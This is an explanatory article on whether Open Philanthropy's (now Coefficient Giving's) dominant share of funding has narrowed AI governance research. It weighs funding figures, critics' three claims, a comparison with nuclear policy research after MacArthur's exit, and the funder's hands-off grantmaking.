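# Defenses of concentrated philanthropic funding in AI governance research

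## The funder, the field and the charge of narrowing

AI governance research studies the rules, institutions and practices that could steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. For about a decade, much of its philanthropic funding has come from one American grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics say that dependence on a single funder has narrowed the field's range of questions, methods and conclusions. Defenders reply that the field would not exist without this funder, that it leaves its grantees free, and that it has paid people to disagree with it. They add that its willingness to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed allows for unorthodox work, and that one large funder coordinates better than many small ones.

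### Who decides

Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Instead of hiring staff for it, they joined with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007, to build a separate organisation that would research causes and recommend grants. This became Open Philanthropy. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, puts the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion, and the foundation still has no employees.

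Coefficient Giving (2025) explained its change of name by saying that it had always meant to advise many donors. It also turned its programme areas into funds open to anyone with enough money. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly four-fifths came from Good Ventures.

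Coefficient Giving's staff formally only recommend grants. *Our Structure* lists the bodies that award them: the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, a social welfare organisation, and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors advise on where the money goes. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes an older arrangement in which most recommendations went to a donor-advised fund, financed mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three board members: Tuna, Moskovitz, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving. The couple therefore have the final say over Good Ventures' money, and they have used it to rule out some subjects.

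Most of the choosing happens at staff level. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders maintained by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications. A member of the programme staff investigates an opportunity and writes the case for a grant. Senior colleagues discuss the case with its author and decide whether to recommend the grant. Open Philanthropy said this stage often took a week or two and typically needed nothing from the applicant. A grants team then does the legal and administrative work. Certain senior staff also have small pools of money from which they can recommend grants without the standard approval.

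Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, described a policy for how closely he and Tuna would question such recommendations, at a time when they approved grants themselves. They were trying out a "50/40/10" rule. They wanted to understand, and feel excited about, at least half of a programme officer's portfolio. For another 40%, they only needed to see how the grants might look exciting to someone with more context. They would defer completely on the last 10%, even where they could see no case for a grant, provided the possible harm was manageable.

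Tuna describes the same deference from the donors' side. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI by watching the evidence build up and trusting the colleagues closest to it. So the donors' personal tastes probably matter less to an AI governance researcher than the size of their fortune would suggest, and the judgement of a few programme officers matters much more.

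### What the funder is looking for

In 2020, Open Philanthropy set out what it wanted from this field in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It defined AI governance broadly, as the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions, inside and outside government, that will affect what AI does to society. It distinguished research, which improves understanding of what good governance would be, from practice and influence, which get good ideas adopted, and it intended to support both.

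Within that definition, Open Philanthropy had a much smaller target. It wanted work that might improve the outcome of "transformative AI", and above all work that might prevent catastrophe. It used the term for software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The software need not have general or superhuman intelligence. In the worst case, a few narrow systems could qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused a large accidental war.

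Having chosen the target, the funder ran into a difficulty that shaped its grants. It often could not tell whether a given policy goal would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty" and worked through what it does to the value of a grant. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

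0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose that the chance of success stays the same, but 20 points of the chance of nothing become a chance of doing equal harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, yet it produces half as much benefit per dollar. A funder that reasons this way and sets a high bar for benefit per dollar will drop a goal because it does not know whether pursuing it would help or harm. Open Philanthropy noted that this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It also means the funder's uncertainty about a policy can decide whether anyone receives money to push for it.

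After this filtering, Open Philanthropy funded research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would be worth pursuing, advocacy for a few goals it had come to believe in, training and advice for governments and companies, and efforts to bring able people into the field. It listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and guessed that 22 of them went almost entirely to that purpose. Seventeen of the 37 dated from 2020, so the field that critics describe is mostly younger than the funder's interest in AI.

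Open Philanthropy conceded that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus. It offered to fund work on nearer and more tractable problems too, whatever the grantee thought about transformative AI, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. Coefficient Giving later took a similar approach in a call for AI governance proposals, which it limited to work on potential catastrophic risks. It told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their odds, but it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from its staff's. A study of discrimination by hiring software, or of copyright in training data, is AI governance research as the 2020 statement defines it, but its author would have to connect it to catastrophic risk before this funder had a reason to pay for it.

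### How concentrated the money is

No public table isolates the money for governance research. The nearest thing is Manifund's digest, which covers AI safety as a whole, technical work included. Its figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, were these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
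| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders together | 32 | 93 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the listed funding in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the second-largest source, the donor adviser Longview. Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 is 54%.

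Both percentages are less certain than they look. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and the smaller one, worth $85 million, supports work on global catastrophic risks in general. Without it, the 2025 share falls to 67%. The public grants database errs in the other direction by omitting some very large awards, including a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026. The $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Some money appears in two rows because the listed funders give to one another. Several entries are guesses because Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants.

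Technical research also receives a large part of the total. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to its chief executive's letter. Coefficient Giving's share of governance funding could be higher or lower than its share of the total.

The fall from 72% to 54%, if it happened, would make funding substantially less concentrated, but governance researchers might not notice much difference. The largest new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in one of the companies that any AI governance regime would have to govern. Manifund lists the foundation's priorities within AI as biological and cyber defence, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation takes no applications for AI safety work. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 is 62%. The Survival and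 Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long made grants, gained Moskovitz as a second donor in 2026, and he is providing $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes hundreds of small grants, is partly funded by a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Some of the growth in funding is more independent. Astralis pools money from over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and supports governance work in Europe and Asia. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, lists governance as its only AI programme. These funders were small or did not appear in the 2025 figures, and if they reach their targets, the 2027 figures will be different.

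### The charge

Critics compare the funder's position with monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A sole buyer can hold prices down because sellers have no one else to sell to. In research, the price matters less than which questions get asked, by whom, and in what terms. AI governance is not a pure monopsony, since universities pay some governance scholars, governments run AI safety institutes, and AI companies employ policy researchers. The comparison fits best for independent non-profits that depend on grants, where a large part of the field works.

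The number of funders does not show how dependent these organisations are. A better test is whether another funder could replace an organisation's main supporter. For the largest grantees, often none could. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Of the other funders in Manifund's table, only Longview gave that much in total in 2025. A governance institute of similar size would have the same difficulty replacing its main funder. A single scholar who needs $100,000 is better placed, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone recommended 88 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000, and several smaller funds work at that scale. Coefficient Giving is thus a dominant funder, in the sense that most of its grantees could not replace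 its money from other sources, chiefly because of its support for institutions.

From this dependence critics draw three claims, which can be true or false separately.

The funder decides who enters the field by paying for the scholarships, fellowships and career advice that bring people in, and then for the institutes that employ them. If programme officers back people whose reasoning they find persuasive, the next cohort will tend to reason as they do, and will later sit on the hiring panels and referee the papers. The field can then narrow without anyone changing their mind, because people who would have worked on other questions take other jobs.

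One version of the charge is that grantees guess what the funder wants and supply it. An organisation that must renew its grant every two or three years has reason to consider how the funder will react before it picks a topic or publishes a criticism. This can happen even if the funder gives no instructions and may sincerely want grantees to speak freely, and there are reports of such self-censorship. Formal freedom does not answer this claim, because the pressure comes from the grantee's forecast of the next funding decision.

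When one funder dominates a field, its mistakes become the field's mistakes. Programme officers have limited time and the usual human biases, so they can wrongly reject a project. If there were several funders of comparable size, the researchers could apply to another, but with only one the project does not happen, and the mistake is hard to discover because there are no results to compare. Smaller funders make this worse if they follow the large one's assessments. In the case of sign uncertainty, if Open Philanthropy was wrong to doubt that some kind of regulation would reduce the danger, that doubt would also have left the research that could have corrected it short of money.

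The claim about blind spots seems the strongest of the three because it requires only that the funder is sometimes wrong and that no other funder of its size is looking for what it misses. It doesn't depend on favouritism by the funder or timidity among grantees, but it is also the hardest to test.

Academics and journalists have raised related complaints. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion with Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich discussed what philanthropy on this scale means for democracy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the expected new donors owe their wealth to those companies.

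Stan's point bears on the hope that new donors will fix the concentration. Anthropic has since gone public, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are themselves heavily exposed to AI. Ten funders whose fortunes depend on the same few share prices would give a researcher more people to ask for money but little protection in a crash. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures would donate to a malaria charity any equity they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. That deals with conflicts of interest, but a funder with no shares could still narrow a field.

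Each of the five defences bears mainly on one of the three claims, and a defence can succeed there while leaving the others untouched.

| Defence | Claim it mainly answers | The reply in brief |
|---|---|---|
| The field would not exist without this funder | Selection | The alternative was a tiny field, not a broader one |
| It leaves its grantees free | Anticipation | Grantees choose their own questions and conclusions |
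| It has paid for disagreement | Blind spots | Paid critics find the errors that staff miss |
| Hits-based giving makes room for unorthodox work | Selection | A funder that accepts many failures can back people whom most evaluators would reject |
| One large funder coordinates better than many | Blind spots | Several funders acting alone would make worse mistakes |

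## The defence that the field would not exist without its main funder

This defence rests on history. When Open Philanthropy arrived, its defenders argue, hardly anyone was paying for research on how to govern transformative AI, and a funder cannot have narrowed a field that its own money created. In steps:

1. In 2015, when Open Philanthropy began to fund this work, few other donors would pay for it, and few would have started without Open Philanthropy.
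2. Open Philanthropy looked for work that others neglected, and hesitated to fund what suited another donor.
3. Its money therefore paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, and no other topic lost anything.
4. A funder that adds research without taking any away has not reduced the range of questions, methods and conclusions in the field.

If all this is true, Open Philanthropy's large share of the money only shows how little everyone else gave. The history mostly holds up. The defence is weaker when it infers that, because others neglected this work, funding it took nothing from other topics. Donors and researchers can react to a large new funder, and the inference holds only if they didn't react much.

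### Who was paying in 2015

In 2015 Open Philanthropy quickly surveyed who was already working on the dangers of advanced AI and published the results as *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It found one large donor, Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, to pass on as research grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical work on AI safety, had taken in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran on about £700,000 a year. The other organisations in the survey were too new to have a budget figure.

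The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals drew about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million, roughly ten times what Musk had given. So there were willing researchers and no money for most of them, which is what the defence needs. But the same figure counts against the strong claim that the field would not exist at all. Hundreds of applicants wanted to do some kind of AI safety work before Open Philanthropy had a programme in it, and the call already covered liability law, autonomous weapons, privacy, labour markets and AI policy alongside computer science. Without Open Philanthropy there would probably have been a small field with a somewhat different mix of topics. (Even this comparison isn't clean, since Open Philanthropy put some of its own money into that round.)

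By the following year Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In a 2016 essay also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size, and that interested government funders seemed to work under heavy constraints. He also saw few projects ready to take a grant, and expected the cause to need a lot of senior staff time before it needed much money. He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think through how governments, companies and researchers should respond as AI advanced. This helps the defence, because an equally rich donor with no staff to spare would have found little to fund.

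All of this is the funder's own account, and a funder that picks causes because they are neglected has a reason to see neglect. Still, in 2015 and 2016 Open Philanthropy had very few grants in the area to defend. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the evidence of neglect left "plenty of room for doubt", because well-funded AI companies might end up covering every relevant angle. Those companies have since hired policy researchers, but they are badly placed to supply independent research on how to regulate them.

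Open Philanthropy also had a working rule against duplicating other donors. It tried to know the other funders in an area, and it hesitated to fund anything that looked like a natural fit for one of them. It reasoned that such a grant would probably either slightly speed up work the other donor was about to fund or pay for something that donor had turned down for good reason. A funder that follows this rule will seldom pay for work that someone else would have funded. But if smaller donors follow it too, they will avoid projects that look like a natural fit for Open Philanthropy, and any of those that Open Philanthropy rejects will go unfunded.

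### Share and volume

Critics tend to cite the funder's share of the money, while defenders cite the amount it added. Suppose, for example, that donors give $10 million a year to AI governance research, $1 million to each of ten topics. A new funder then adds $40 million a year to two of the topics. Its share is 40/50, or 80%, but no topic has less money than before. On these figures the defence succeeds, because the field still studies everything it used to study, even though it has become far more concentrated.

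In this example, other donors might respond to the new funder by withdrawing $5 million of their existing funding from the other eight topics, either because they think the field no longer needs their money or because they follow the new funder into its two favourites.

| Millions of dollars a year | Before | New funder arrives | $5M of old money leaves the field | $5M of old money moves to the two favourites |
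|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two favoured topics | 2 | 42 | 42 | 47 |
| Eight other topics | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| New funder's share | 0% | 80% | 89% | 80% |

Either way, the eight topics fall from $1 million each to an average of $375,000, and some would presumably close, so the charge of narrowing is correct in these cases. Yet if the old money moves to the two favourites, the new funder's share is still 80% and the total is still $50 million, the same as when no topic lost money. The argument therefore can't be settled from the share or the total. Settling it would require tracking what the other donors did, topic by topic.

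A topic can lose researchers even if it keeps its funding. Suppose each of the eight topics depends on one outstanding person, and the two rich topics hire four of these people. All eight topics keep their $1 million, so a table of grants would show no loss, but four have lost the person best able to use the money. The defence fails here too, at least for those four topics, unless the people who leave can train successors.

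Open Philanthropy's list of grants from 2015 to 2020 gives some idea of where the researchers it funded came from. Most of the 22 grants it counted as almost wholly for AI governance went to established universities and think tanks, among them Yale, Stanford, RAND, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. An analyst at RAND who spends a year on transformative AI gives up a year of other work. Since several of these places specialise in security and foreign policy, that work may often have been on arms control or military technology, in which case much of the loss fell outside AI governance. This is a guess, and if the analyst would otherwise have studied police use of facial recognition, the loss would be within AI governance.

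But Open Philanthropy also paid for scholarships and training, which enlarge the supply of researchers. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its appeal to other donors, reports that over 4,500 people had taken BlueDot Impact's courses. The appeal also describes how Open Philanthropy's money attracts other money. Many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. When one of these grantees receives a dollar from another donor, it can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, so the other donor's gift goes about twice as far. This is the opposite of crowding out, but it depends on another donor giving first.

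### What other foundations chose to fund

Several donors besides Open Philanthropy, some of them large, have funded AI governance. This suggests that its presence did not drive other donors away.

In 2017 the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Knight Foundation and others put $27 million into the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, run by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Much of its work dealt with systems already in use, such as those in courts and the media. That year Open Philanthropy made three grants that it later classed as almost entirely for AI governance. AI governance research in the broad sense therefore had other backers from early on, so the defence is plausible only for the part of the field concerned with transformative AI.

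In October 2025, ten American foundations launched a much larger effort, Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people a stake in the future of AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the partners support the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. Spread evenly, the $500 million would come to $100 million a year, about a quarter of Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025.

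The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the coalition's first pooled grants, made in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government; the Center for Democracy and Technology, for work on civil rights; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which connects researchers who work with communities. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will host discussions in public libraries about how communities could direct the use of AI. The coalition set aside a further $10 million for an open call that summer.

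None of the grant descriptions mentions catastrophe or transformative AI. The coalition's security theme comes closest, since it covers high standards for AI developers, but eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* illustrates that theme with automated decisions and driverless cars. The pooled grants are only part of the $500 million. The partner foundations also make their own grants, which could differ.

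So far, though, the coalition's choices support the claim that others would not have paid for the work on catastrophic AI risk that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded. Its ten rich foundations looked at AI at a time of intense public interest and mostly chose other problems. They may have left catastrophic risk alone because Coefficient Giving already funded it, which would be a kind of crowding out, but their existing interests explain the choice at least as well. They had been giving to education, journalism, the arts and workers' rights for years, and their AI grants look much like the rest of their giving.

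The coalition is also some evidence against displacement. In terms of the example above, donors to the other eight topics did not leave when the large funder arrived, and they eventually gave more. The coalition is weaker evidence about the years before 2025, when a researcher on AI and labour might have waited a long time for a grant of this size.

### Nuclear policy research after its largest funder left

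No one can directly test whether AI governance research would exist without Open Philanthropy. The closest comparison is nuclear weapons policy research, which lost its largest funder. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supported that field since the 1980s, announced its withdrawal in February 2021, made about $30 million in final grants, and ended the programme in 2024.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the field's $47 million a year in philanthropic funding, or just under a third. MacArthur's own estimate of its share was around 45%. Both figures are well below Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding, so a similar exit from AI governance would probably do more damage.

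If MacArthur had been crowding out other donors, some of them should have come back when it left. Toma expected much of the money to return. Longview planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear security, which would have left a gap of only $5 million. Two years later, Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, reported that annual funding had dropped from $50 million to $30 million. He also suggested that smaller donors could give Longview's nuclear grantmakers something like $3 million a year, which implies that the grantmakers had much less to spend than Toma had hoped. The money had not come back even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given donors an obvious reason to fund the field. This is fairly good evidence that MacArthur's grants had mostly added to the field's income, though donors who left years earlier might need longer to return.

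The field did not collapse. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on 62 interviews over 20 months, about half of them with grantees. Ten "anchor" organisations had received $12.8 million in flexible support to help them through the change, and nearly half had found at least some replacement money. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple thought that their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident. These findings are much milder than the massive and perhaps irreversible loss of expertise that Toma had predicted "with very high confidence". However, the evaluation ended just as the money did, so the worst may have come later.

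The withdrawal affected organisations differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost $335,000 a year, which its executive director, Tierney, described as its largest grant. In 2024 he nonetheless called the organisation "very stable" and said it would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the same reporter that the withdrawal was proving disruptive. Both comments appear in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

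The evaluators also reported that a few grantees had noticed women and people of colour who had recently entered the field leaving first, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had also been spending $4.3 million on research to challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack. So the dominant funder had been supporting newcomers and dissent, and both were vulnerable when it left. Critics who hope that AI governance would become more varied if Coefficient Giving shrank should consider that people with unusual views and no tenure might well be the first to leave.

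The same history shows the risk of depending on a main funder. MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field after an assessment for the foundation found no clear path from its grants to its goals in the time it had allowed. Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation had not expected the decision, and he doubted that anyone he knew in the field had. MacArthur is now one of the ten founders of Humanity AI.

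### Objections and replies

A critic can accept this history and still object to how the field developed. The defence compares what happened with a world in which Open Philanthropy gave nothing. Critics usually compare it with one in which the same money went to a wider set of questions or passed through several independent grantmakers. Even if the field would otherwise have been tiny, it does not follow that $40 million had to go to two topics rather than five.

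Defenders can reply that the money was never available for wider distribution. It belonged to a couple who wanted to prevent catastrophes and had no duty to pay for research on hiring software. That is a good answer to an accusation of wrongdoing, but a field can be narrow even if no one did anything wrong.

The defence is stronger for AI governance as a whole than for research on transformative AI. Open Philanthropy broadened the field by funding a subject that almost nobody else was funding. But it also picked most of the questions within that subject, and the absence of other donors doesn't show whether it picked well. Much of the dispute arises because defenders are talking about the whole field while critics are talking about research on transformative AI.

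The argument also gets weaker as other money arrives. In its 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy compared AI safety with climate change, which received $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times what Open Philanthropy estimated for AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety, compared with the $10 million and a few small institutes of 2015. Open Philanthropy still called the field underfunded, but it now meant that the total was too small for the size of the danger, whereas in 2015 it had meant that there was hardly any money at all.

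Only the older meaning does much to support the claim that the funder displaced nothing. In a field with half a billion dollars a year, a new grant is much more likely to draw someone away from another grantee, or to pay for a project that another donor would have taken on, though the field may well deserve more money. Defenders can answer that later donors found institutions and trained people to support because somebody had funded them early. That is probably true, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for it, but it does not justify Coefficient Giving's share of the funding in 2026.

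The hardest objection concerns the word "neglected". How much money a topic gets is a matter of fact, but somebody has to decide which topics are worth counting. In his essay, for example, Karnofsky ranked the effects of automation on jobs and inequality below misuse and accidents because they would probably develop gradually, were less likely to be catastrophic, and were "somewhat less neglected". The first two reasons are judgements about how bad the problem is, and they would have lowered its ranking even if nobody had been funding work on it.

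The same judgement affects policy research. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy was typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst risks, and often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. A researcher developing rules for smaller harms might find no funding anywhere, and Open Philanthropy would still not see a gap that it ought to fill.

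Defenders can reply that every funder has to define its problem, that Open Philanthropy published its definition, and that donors with other views were free to act on them, as the 2017 initiative and Humanity AI did. This reply works for topics that other foundations care about, such as AI and labour, but it is weak for questions about catastrophic risk that Open Philanthropy thought unpromising. The foundations interested in workers and democracy were not looking for such questions, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to go, and the rule of funding what others neglect does not help work that no donor likes.

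### The funder's position in October 2025

Open Philanthropy now acknowledges that its large share of AI safety funding has drawbacks. In its 2025 appeal, it said that it and Good Ventures provided a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy, and that "others can correct our blind spots and make new bets". For example, it had been slow to see that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was now catching up, and was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting some of that research in the meantime.

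For governance work, it gave two more specific reasons to want other donors. The first is that Good Ventures declines some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding, and these may include grants to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. The second is that a right-of-centre group gains credibility from right-of-centre money, and a group working on European policy gains it from European money. A dollar from Good Ventures may therefore buy less influence than a dollar from another donor, even if the research is identical. A dominant funder can't solve this by giving more or being more open-minded.

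Open Philanthropy said that when outside donors ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" funding means the least valuable grants that Good Ventures is still willing to make. At that ratio, $1 million from an outside donor does as much good as an additional $2–5 million from Good Ventures.

This estimate comes from an adviser that wants clients, and the appeal includes no calculation to support it. But if it is roughly right, it counts against the defence. A funder with no constraints would move its money to the better grants until the difference disappeared. The difference persists because Good Ventures rules some grants out, and because some grantees cannot take more of its money without losing independence or influence. A general shortage of money could not explain the ratio by itself,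 since it would make Good Ventures' own last grants more valuable too. The ratio is therefore a rough measure, from the funder's own staff, of how much value is lost when one donor supplies most of the money. It is probably an underestimate, because it includes only the gaps that the staff have noticed.

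## The defence that the funder leaves its grantees free

Even if Open Philanthropy created the field, it might still have told its grantees what to study. Its defenders say it practised hands-off grantmaking, choosing whom to fund and leaving the research questions and conclusions to the grantees. If they are right, dozens of institutes could depend on the same donor and still disagree about almost everything.

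How far this answers the charge of narrowing depends on which decisions the funder gives up. It can exert control at four points:

| Point of control | What the funder decides | Open Philanthropy's stated practice |
|---|---|---|
| The field | Which problems it will pay people to study | Work that bears on catastrophic risks from AI |
| The grantees | Which people and organisations get the money | It declines most of what it sees |
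| The terms of a project | The question, methods, products and budget | Few strings and a lot of flexibility |
| The conclusions | What grantees find and publish | Disagreement with the funder is normal |

Open Philanthropy has always been open about choosing the field and the grantees. When its defenders call it hands-off, they mean only that it does not set the terms of projects or influence their conclusions.

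A funder can leave its grantees free and still narrow the range of views in a field. Suppose 100 researchers apply for money to study whether governments should license the developers of advanced AI. Half expect licensing to work and half expect it to fail. The funder picks ten, nine of them from the first group because it finds their proposals better reasoned, and then leaves all ten alone. Unless the evidence changes some minds, they will publish nine papers in favour of licensing and one against, even though nobody told them what to write.

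So this defence does little to answer the claim about selection. It bears mainly on the claim that grantees supply what the funder wants.

### The claim in the funder's own words

Karnofsky set out the principle in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving", the policy of accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. Where possible, he wanted to support strong leaders "with no strings (or minimal strings) attached", rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out plans that appealed to the funder. He thought whoever understood a problem most deeply should make the decisions, and for the same reason he wanted to defer to his own programme officers, as in the 50/40/10 rule he described a year later.

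A funder that leaves its grantees free depends heavily on choosing the right people. Karnofsky's ideal grant began with a trusted colleague who was very excited about somebody with an unusual approach that few others appreciated. He acknowledged that programme officers were sometimes friends with many of the people best suited to receive grants, but he thought that excluding friends would mean missing too many good opportunities. He wanted safeguards, such as always telling decision-makers about relevant connections. But a funder that places few conditions on its grants has fewer chances to correct a bad choice later, so any bias in its choice of people matters more.

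Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI governance and policy, gave a fuller account in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that the AI teams "spend almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas". He said they paid many people and organisations to develop, debate and promote policies, and that these grantees often advocated different and sometimes nearly opposite ones. He added that most of the money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for particular measures, because so much about AI risk was uncertain.

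Muehlhauser's statement about advocacy is about how his colleagues spent their time. A programme officer who never lobbies for licensing can still affect its prospects by deciding how many of its supporters and opponents to fund.

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy had aimed from the start to give grantees "substantial flexibility" to pursue the approaches they found promising. It had therefore funded people who disagreed about both the dangers and the remedies, and it regarded this as a strength. They listed among its current principles support for experts who disagree with the funder and with each other. But Open Philanthropy had already chosen the problem, and the flexibility applied to ways of tackling it.

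These statements are consistent across nine years, which is some evidence that the policy was sincere. However, they all come from the funder, and the terms of its grants are better evidence.

### General support and project grants

A grantee's freedom depends largely on whether its grant is general support, which it can spend according to its own priorities, or a project grant, which pays for specified work. *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy's open call for work on AI governance, explained how the funder treated each type in 2024.

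An applicant with a research project was supposed to choose a question from six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and analysis of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy said it would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects if they were relevant to catastrophic risks. It expected a good proposal to identify its research questions and often an audience. If staff liked the proposal, the applicant could then "clarify and evolve" it in dialogue with the person investigating the grant.

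A conversation before approval gave the funder a way to influence the research question and methods, even if it left the researcher alone afterwards. The conversation might lead only to minor budget changes, or it might replace the original question, and outsiders seldom learn which. The call for proposals left more freedom over conclusions. Open Philanthropy said a useful project might argue that an existing policy proposal was unfeasible or unwise, and it acknowledged that a study's policy implications would often depend on its findings.

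General support leaves more decisions to the grantee, but it was harder to get because Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for it and expected an organisation's plans to closely match its past successes. An institute known for its work on chip exports might want to spend half its budget on designing international treaties. It could do so if it already had general support, but if it was applying for that support, the change of direction would count against it. Open Philanthropy would advise it to seek a project grant instead, for which staff would have to approve of the treaty work itself. General support therefore went mainly to organisations whose plans the funder could already predict.

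New grantees had less security. Open Philanthropy typically started them with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and considered renewal after seeing some results, so they could feel pressure to win renewal almost immediately.

### The founding grant to Georgetown's security centre

Open Philanthropy's grant to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is unusually well documented publicly. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years, which Georgetown used to set up CSET as a think tank in Washington. The grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists the purpose as policy analysis where national and international security meet emerging technologies, with an initial focus on AI. Muehlhauser investigated the grant.

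Open Philanthropy had clear views about what the centre was for. It expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI and wanted them to have good technical advice. It also thought that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It was backing a particular leader, Jason Matheny, a former director of the American intelligence community's research agency, who had the necessary experience of government. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, the centre's first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

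The funder also wrote that it had two worries: heavy regulation of AI could be premature, and CSET might bring about such regulation by drawing attention to AI. It was somewhat reassured because it believed CSET shared its caution. It said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

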